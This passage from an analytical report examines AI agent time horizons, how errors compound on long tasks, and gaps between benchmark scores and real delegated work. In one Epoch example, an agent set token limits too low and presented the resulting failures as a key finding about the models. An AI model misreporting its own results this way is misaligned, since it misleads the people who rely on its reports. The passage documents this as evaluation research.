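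METR found similar exponential growth in horizons outside software, but the horizons themselves can be very different lengths. It also says that a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any 2-hour intellectual task. In some fields, a horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tested models on understanding videos, how long a task takes people was only weakly related to whether the models succeeded. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of workplace tasks. If a model does about as well on one-day tasks as on one-hour tasks, its success curve is nearly flat, and a change of a few percentage points in its success rate can move its 50 percent horizon by days.

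A more hostile critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours comes from converting models' scores on a separate index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units, and METR never measured it directly. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

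Even these smaller ratios are a strong reason not to use a horizon from tidy software tasks to predict how well models will do a company's daily work. But they don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it measures. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and a gap of 33 or 41 times is well within that range.

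## Does success on short tasks predict success on long ones?

If a long task were just a series of short ones, each as hard as it would be on its own, results on short tasks would be enough to predict results on long ones. A simple calculation based on this assumption is accurate in some cases but badly wrong in others.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n.

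| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column uses a formula that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from p^n. Success falls to a chosen rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the longest task an agent can complete at rate s about ten times as long. A short-task benchmark can therefore be nearly saturated while agents are still making large gains on long tasks.

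Agents can also repair their errors. If an agent catches and fixes a share r of them, its chance of completing the task becomes:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If an agent gets 99 percent of steps right (p) and corrects 90 percent of its errors (r), one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. Its success rate over 100 steps is then 90 percent, compared with 37 percent if it corrects none. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect. A coding agent can often find its errors by running tests and then fix them, but an agent that has sent a wrong payment may be unable to reverse it. Single-step tests don't measure r, because they give the agent no later step in which to find a mistake.

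### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50 percent horizon, then:

success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of three-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its 50 percent horizon. Its 99 percent horizon would be about one seventieth of its 50 percent horizon.

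The assumption of a constant failure rate was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes and 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. It was less accurate for GPT-5. In August 2025, METR estimated that model's 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes and its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. A constant failure rate would have put the 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes.

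One ratio proves little, because both horizons are uncertain, but other models deviate in the same direction. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

success = exp(−(t/c)^κ)

Here c sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models at the time, and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 corresponds to a κ of about 0.67. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and stopped assuming a constant rate.

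The choice of curve matters most for work that demands high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long. A company that needs 99 percent reliability therefore can't use METR's results to determine how long a task it can give an agent.

### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

A falling failure rate suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it has understood the task. Alternatively, as Ord suggested in a 2025 footnote, each task could have its own constant failure rate, with some tasks harder per minute than others.

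Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 50 percent horizon of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours. On 20-minute tasks, the agent passes 63 percent of the hard ones and 97 percent of the easy ones, or 80 percent overall. On 90-minute tasks, it passes 12.5 percent of the hard ones and 88 percent of the easy ones, or 50 percent overall. The ratio of the overall 80 percent horizon to the overall 50 percent horizon is 0.22, well below the 0.32 expected if all tasks shared one constant failure rate, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. Success falls slowly on long tasks because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones.

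Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mix of constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's form if the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's curve meets this condition. Tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works could produce the same curve, so the horizon chart can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

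If every task had its own constant failure rate, passing a task four times in a row would be as hard as passing one four times as long, so the horizon for four straight successes would be a quarter of the ordinary one. In Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which Zhao cites, that horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, so agents were more consistent than they would be with constant failure rates. In Zhao's model, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

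However, Zhao's conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. If longer tasks were harder from the start, the results would look the same. The evidence also depends on how METR measured task lengths. In the newer task set, nine of the ten strongest models showed a statistically clear rise, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

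### The same steps in a longer task

An experimenter can avoid this problem by making a task longer without changing its steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model got a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and the hundredth addition is about as hard as the first.

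When Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, it was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns (p) also fell instead of staying constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone hurt them. The largest models lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history. But all of these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers grew, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

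Reasoning models could also do far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5 made about one error every 9,800 steps and Claude one every 1,900. Both would have scored above 99.9 percent on a test of single additions, and the test would have needed tens of thousands of items to separate them reliably.

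Those were the leading models of 2025, while two controlled follow-ups from 2026 used open models rather than the best commercial ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored the parts of each step separately, using Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhao tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next.

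Zhao's chains came in short and long versions that began with the same steps. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 (72 percent) when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the shared steps was 32 percentage points lower in 96-step chains than in 48-step chains. Reasoning therefore didn't prevent longer chains from lowering these models' success on the same steps. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens.

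The second half of the long chain was also riskier than the first. If the risk had been equal, Qwen3-8B's success rate on each chain over 48 steps would have been the square of its rate over 24. The actual rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, error rates returned to about the level of a short chain. Short-task results therefore predicted performance well again once the model was given a correct value midway, but these were arithmetic exercises without tools.

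Current models also do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes that must carry out a series of events. In one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's score in the Claude Code harness fell by a similar amount. Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness. The benchmark doesn't keep the difficulty of each step fixed, so the decline could come from the ordinary compounding of errors or from harder steps.

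### When later work builds on earlier work

In real projects, an agent's later work also depends on what it did earlier. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to measure how much difficulty this adds beyond ordinary compounding. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80 percent of the time, it should complete all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, something else is making the long task harder. Their measure, the *horizon residual*, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual rate. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. It would be zero if compounding fully explained the actual rate.

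*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with real software. Its 100 chains of related bugs, most of them three bugs long, come from 54 Python projects. In one condition, the agent starts each bug with all the earlier ones correctly fixed. In the other, it starts with the code left by its own earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed by two models that have since been superseded.

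| Model | Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | its own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | correct | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | its own | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

When the starting code was correct, the later bugs were, if anything, easier to fix, so the fall to 28.2 percent comes from the state of the code rather than from harder bugs.

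Across seven models, agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from correct code, but only 36.5 percent when they started from their own. The share of chains in which they fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0 to 17.0 percent. Multiplying the 58.9 percent success rate across three bugs predicts a similar share, 20.4 percent. Most of the drop in bugs fixed apparently came from chains where the agent had already failed at least once. Short-task results therefore predicted quite well how often an agent would fix every bug in a chain, but greatly overstated how many it would fix after a mistake.

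Jin and colleagues traced 318 of 663 later failures to bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from correct code. Luck may explain some of these, but it can't explain a 48-point gap in success rates. When they could trace a failure to a single file, the cause was about nine times as likely to be an omission by the agent as an unnecessary change. In one chain, the correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed, even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug. Some of these cases are unfair to the agent, since the earlier report may not have shown what later work would need.

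*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences, with 98 development goals from seven projects. Models scored above 80 percent when they worked on each goal separately, starting from correct code. When they built continuously on their own code, the best score was 38.03 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent. These scores give partial credit, so multiplying them together would not predict the result for a whole project.

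### What only long tasks exercise

The failures in these studies point to abilities that short tasks barely test, such as keeping constraints in mind. In SWE-Milestone, an agent has to add features without breaking old ones, and each goal comes with an average of about 6,200 tests of existing behaviour. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but the damage to existing ones built up until it held back new work. A single-issue test also checks that old features still work, but it ends before the damage can build up.

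Long tasks also require an agent to notice its old mistakes, and a record of its earlier work is of little use if it doesn't. When an agent in ChainSWE moves on to the third bug, it gets only the new report, which doesn't mention that its first fix was incomplete. In 40 percent of the failures that Jin and colleagues traced to earlier work, the agent's new fix broke code that had been working. Keeping the whole conversation from one bug to the next raised the average only from 36.5 to 36.9 percent, though GPT-5.5 gained almost five points.

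Another is *managing limited context*. Context is the text a model can consider at one time. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, nearly 500 steps separated reading the account codes from submitting the form. Many harnesses shorten the history by having a model summarize it, but this can lose details that matter later. In ChainSWE, agents fixed 27.7 percent of third bugs with the full history and 20.6 percent when the harness summarized it.

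A more selective record may work better. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) keeps a separate record of the task, adds only facts that an independent check has confirmed, and uses that record to choose the next piece of work. On the full OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, the harness raised the share of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 2.8 to 8.3 percent. On a small subset, Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate rose from 20.0 to 34.3 percent. The harness adds planning and checking as well as memory, so these gains don't show how much the record contributes.

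Controlled evidence on *revising a plan* is more limited. A few OSWorld 2.0 tasks test this directly by changing a rule while the agent is working. Giving an agent more time doesn't necessarily lead it to a better plan. In SWE-Milestone, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 8.2 hours per project in OpenAI's harness and 18.8 hours in another that let it keep retrying, but scored slightly lower in the second. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on 77 command-line tasks, reports that a large share of the total cost came from the final hour of runs that never succeeded. But many of those runs were still making progress, so stopping them early would also have lost useful work.

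In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorted agent failures into six groups, including decline as context accumulates. They conclude that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer and that success on the parts of a task doesn't reliably mean success on the whole. Both would be true if p^n were the full explanation, so neither alone shows that long tasks need a separate ability. Studies that compare the same steps in short and long tasks, such as ChainSWE and Zhao's, provide stronger evidence. Albayaydh and colleagues also find that extra scaffolding doesn't consistently make agents more reliable, which fits the mixed results for summaries and memory.

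### What an average success rate hides

Predictions for long tasks usually start from an average success rate, but agents with the same average can be very different. The three agents in the table each succeed in 80 percent of attempts but differ in pass^8 (eight passes out of eight).

| How the successes are spread | Average | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 17% |
| always passes half the tasks, 60% chance on the rest | 80% | 51% |
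| always passes 80% of tasks, never passes the rest | 80% | 80% |

Measured results fall between the extremes. Claude Opus 5's pass^3 on Toolathlon was 73.1 percent, but would have been 52 percent if the model had the same chance of success on every task. Successes were also concentrated on certain tasks in the repeated runs analysed by Microsoft and by Nguyen and Fithian. In METR's runs, the horizon for four successes in a row was shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, so a model with an ordinary horizon of two hours would have a horizon of about 50 minutes for four successes in a row.

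How well success on short jobs predicts success on a long task depends on whether the task repeats one job or combines different ones. Suppose one agent has mastered 80 percent of jobs and can't do the rest, while another has an 80 percent chance of success on any job. If a company needs one kind of job done eight times, the first agent will succeed every time or never, and a trial run will show which. If a task combines eight different jobs chosen at random, each agent has about a 17 percent chance of completing it. After a failure, retrying would help the second agent, but the first would fail at the same point again.

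## How do benchmark results compare with real long-running work?

Some evaluations measure how well agents do long jobs by tracking them on work that somebody needed done. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their staff give to agents, and Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress, has tried agents on its employees' work. Other studies keep a benchmark's tasks but have people judge the results. Agents mostly do worse in these evaluations than on benchmarks, though part of the gap comes from different definitions of success.

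### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measures success on its researchers' requests. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and groups the rest by how long it estimates a person would need. In a November update, OpenAI compared March with October using a revised method. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

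| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't measure only the agents' improvement. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress. They may also have learned which jobs agents get wrong and stopped assigning them, which would make the progress look larger than it was.

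Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of requests to write code for inference and serving (running finished models). If researchers moved a fifth of their requests from the second type to the first, the average success rate would rise by 11 points even if the agents stayed the same. The September data show a notable rise in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August, so some shift of this kind happened. It is unclear how much this shift affected tasks of two to eight hours.

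Counting only unaided successes leaves out a lot of useful work. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70 percent of such tasks with or without help, at least twice the unaided rate. An intervention might rescue a failing attempt or just add a preference the researcher forgot to mention, but in both cases someone had to stay involved.

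### From success rates to internal horizons

Google has also released data on internal tasks, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares both companies' internal 80 percent horizons with horizons inferred from benchmarks. When the comparison uses the same models for both, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

For the best model available on September 1, the ratios are 133 at OpenAI and 177 at Google, which imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. For *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

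OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The geometric midpoints of the two time bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 (0.46/0.54) in the first band and 0.54 (0.35/0.65) in the second. The slope of METR's logistic curve is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these odds, or 0.46 per doubling. The curve through these two points and the corresponding curve for March give the following horizons.

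| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. However, the data begin at two-hour tasks, so this estimate extrapolates to much shorter tasks and depends on the curve having the right shape.

Naam also observes that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. In the table, agents' odds of success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and may explain the slower growth. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon grew by only about 30 percent. At that rate, the 50 percent horizon doubled roughly every five months, which isn't drastically slower than the 3.6 months reported for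 METR's tasks. Naam's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80 percent, though that is a reasonable choice for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam calculates benchmark horizons by converting general scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. A general score can misrepresent a model's ability in software work, which makes up most of METR's tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the general index but 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and 167. The general index would therefore make Astra's software horizon look too long and Fable's too short.

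This error is too small to explain a 33-fold gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the latest rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July, scored 162, four points below Astra, so two points probably represent a few months of progress at most.

The conversion into hours is less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon at roughly one to two hours in February. Doubling every 3.6 months from there gives four to eight hours by September, or 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That makes Naam's ratio of 33 look more reasonable than 133. But AISI's cybersecurity tests in July gave an 80 percent horizon of about 14 hours with a large token budget, so a much longer benchmark horizon can't be ruled out.

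Some critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, the ratio of 133 is unfair, because it compares the best model from any developer with the agents that OpenAI's staff use. The ratio of 33 avoids this problem because it compares the same models. Anthropic hasn't published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents do better on its own staff's work.

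Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. A researcher may ask for something that no agent could do unaided, perhaps because it needs a password the agent doesn't have or because the idea itself doesn't work. If a share u of the delegated tasks is impossible and the agent succeeds on a share p of the rest, then:

observed success = (1 − u) × p

If 20 percent of tasks were impossible (u = 20 percent), even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80 percent of all tasks, however short they were. An ordinary agent would fall short of 80 percent at every task length, so it would have no 80 percent horizon. The next table recalculates OpenAI's October horizons for the possible tasks only and reduces Naam's ratio of 33 in proportion.

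| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 21 |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 12 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes | 7 |

The true share of impossible requests is unknown and surely varies by type of work. Agents completed 79 percent of the monitoring requests, so at most 21 percent of those can have been impossible.

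METR and OpenAI may also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the code. If so, a task that OpenAI lists as two hours could take one of METR's testers much longer. If the newcomer needs three times as long and one delegated task in five is impossible, the ratio of 33 falls to about 4. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither is extreme, and together they would account for most of the gap.

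Differences in how time is measured also complicate the comparison. A post on Ftrain quotes Anthropic on why its usage data can't be compared with METR's horizons. Stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, when METR's best horizon was nearly five hours. But the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran, not how long the work would take a human, and each stretch ends when the user interrupts Claude or Claude pauses to ask for feedback.

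Some gap probably remains after these corrections. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

People's judgments can also differ from automated scores for the same piece of work. METR measured this difference on code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. In a real project, a developer submits a fix as a *pull request* (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

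METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56 percent) passed the tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed all 265 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They approved only 68 percent of these, so METR divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. This adjustment raises the share of the models' attempts that maintainers would have merged from about 21 percent to just over 30 percent, which is 24 points below the automatic score. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests wouldn't have been merged.

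Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. The faults were milder in some newer models. Claude Opus 4's fixes were approved only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone.

The models had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, while a human developer would usually revise the work. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The review was lenient in one respect, since maintainers ignored missing tests. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human fixes.

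There is only weak evidence that newer models were improving faster on the benchmark than at real work. The gap between automatic scores and approval rates widened by 9.6 points a year, but this fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, approval rates rose faster than automatic scores. The newest model in the study predates Claude Opus 5's score of 96.0 percent by about ten months, so the gap for current models could be quite different.

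METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found a similar problem on larger jobs. Agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench study. METR chose one run per task at random and judged by hand whether a maintainer could merge it without much extra work. The agents often got the main functionality right but left problems with tests, formatting or code quality. METR's staff reviewed only one model's code and knew that AI had written it, so the later study used maintainers who didn't know who wrote the code.

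### Work for an employer or a client

In February, Epoch AI senior researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to five categories of regular work at Epoch, including graphic design and planning research projects. Agents have to gather context and use tools, and graders check the results against the requirements for a human employee. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

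The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Every result at that level would have needed revision or rejection, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so this doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of Epoch's work.

Two failures show what the missing 35 percent can involve. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable had many examples of Epoch's chart style but produced a graphic too crowded to communicate its point. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran, or whether the chart contained the right numbers, could have passed both.

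Hong (2026) tested six models in a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch wrote these tasks and set the standard, so the scores partly reflect one organization's preferences. The choice of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that agents have mastered, the average score could stay low while agents take over more of the work.

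The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites results in which the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent. About 46 percent of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36 percent were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 was already available in August 2025, so these results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Many freelance projects also take longer than two hours, roughly the task length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, so project length, as well as clients' standards, probably explains some of the low success rate.

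### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November update includes tasks that a program can't easily check. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers score. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments.

Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. If both findings hold for the same designs, a design can clear the bar without being useful.

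METR (2026) used the argument test in September to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. The test is based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. If the ratings come from people, a model loses points for disagreeing with them even when its reasoning is better. The evaluation was preliminary because METR used five tasks in all and had ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

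One explanation for the gap between models' judgment and their coding ability is *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well when a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, whereas a good choice of research direction may take months to recognize. Better tests won't necessarily make progress easy to follow. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

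### Long jobs that agents have finished

Agents have also completed work that would take people days or weeks. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, an agent has to write its own version of a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that agents had completed some of these tasks, which it described as week-long.

For current agents, the chance to check their own work may matter more than the length of the job. Agents can rebuild a whole program in MirrorCode, where they can compare their version with the original at any time and correct the differences. But they can't make a chart that Epoch would publish, and they have no comparable way to find out whether a chart is clear or an experiment is sound.

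OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35 percent success rate on unaided tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition allows for human help and an agent can finish some long tasks while failing many shorter ones.

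Other records from OpenAI suggest that better benchmark scores came with real changes in use. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another human-staffed channel. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't rely on a classifier's labels, but better internal software could explain some of the changes. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but available computing power had grown too.

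In the November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its headcount to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but researchers would be unlikely to answer this way if agents mostly created extra work. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. This spending shows that researchers rely on agents, but it doesn't measure how much research resulted.

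Demand for long tasks has grown outside OpenAI as well. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. The figure is based on requests, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks Codex completed.

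The broadest claim about real use comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential company information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research.

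The doubling is partly a benchmark result because it relies on Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Readers could learn more about real work from the evidence that AI caused most of the doubling, but Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

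## How can tests be kept informative?

Studies of real work are slow, and outsiders can rarely repeat them because the tasks belong to one company. Fixed tests are still the quickest way to compare new models, so it matters whether they can stay useful after the best scores converge.

### Replacing the tasks

When a benchmark saturates, its makers usually release a harder one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice "retire-and-replace." Harder tasks can reveal differences between models again, as Terminal-Bench's revisions did, but progress cannot be tracked across versions until someone runs the same model on both.

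New tasks also take a lot of skilled labor. At the rates its makers reported, building Toolathlon's 108 tasks and checking each one once would take roughly 1,100 hours. Longer tasks take far more, because people have to do them to find out how long they take. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR paid developers $150 an hour in one experiment and $50 in the next. At those rates, timing three people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would cost between $180,000 and $540,000. Testing the agents is expensive too, since week-long work can take them billions of tokens. If each attempt used two billion tokens, at an illustrative price of $1 per million, six attempts at each of the thirty tasks would cost $360,000 for every new model.

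Dropping solved tasks saves money but adds no information about which model is better. Suppose two models pass 92 and 88 of 100 tasks, including the same 80. Without those 80 tasks, their scores are 60 and 40 percent. The gap has grown from 4 points to 20, but it is still a difference of four tasks, and chance explains it just as easily. The shorter test also can't show whether a new model fails any of the dropped tasks, which earlier models passed. And if the test's makers keep only the tasks that one model failed, that model will look worse than an equally good one, because some of its failures were bad luck.

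Keeping tasks hidden protects against memorized answers, but Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that private tests saturate more slowly. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Nicholas Carlini, who had no part in making CORE-Bench Hard, found several of its scoring errors.

Rotating the questions, as LiveBench does, limits how long any answer can circulate, but it also adds noise to comparisons over time. A model that can do 80 percent of the possible tasks will score about 80 percent on a fresh set of 100, with a standard error of 4 points. The difference between its scores on two such sets has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a change of 10 points could be luck. Keeping some tasks in every edition reduces this noise, but those tasks stay exposed for longer.

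Automatic generation is by far the cheapest way to get new tasks, and those in TASTE cost less than $3 each. However, the difficulty of generated tasks depends on the model that writes them, so switching to a newer model would make later scores incomparable with earlier ones, much as a new version of the benchmark would.

### What CORE-Bench could still measure

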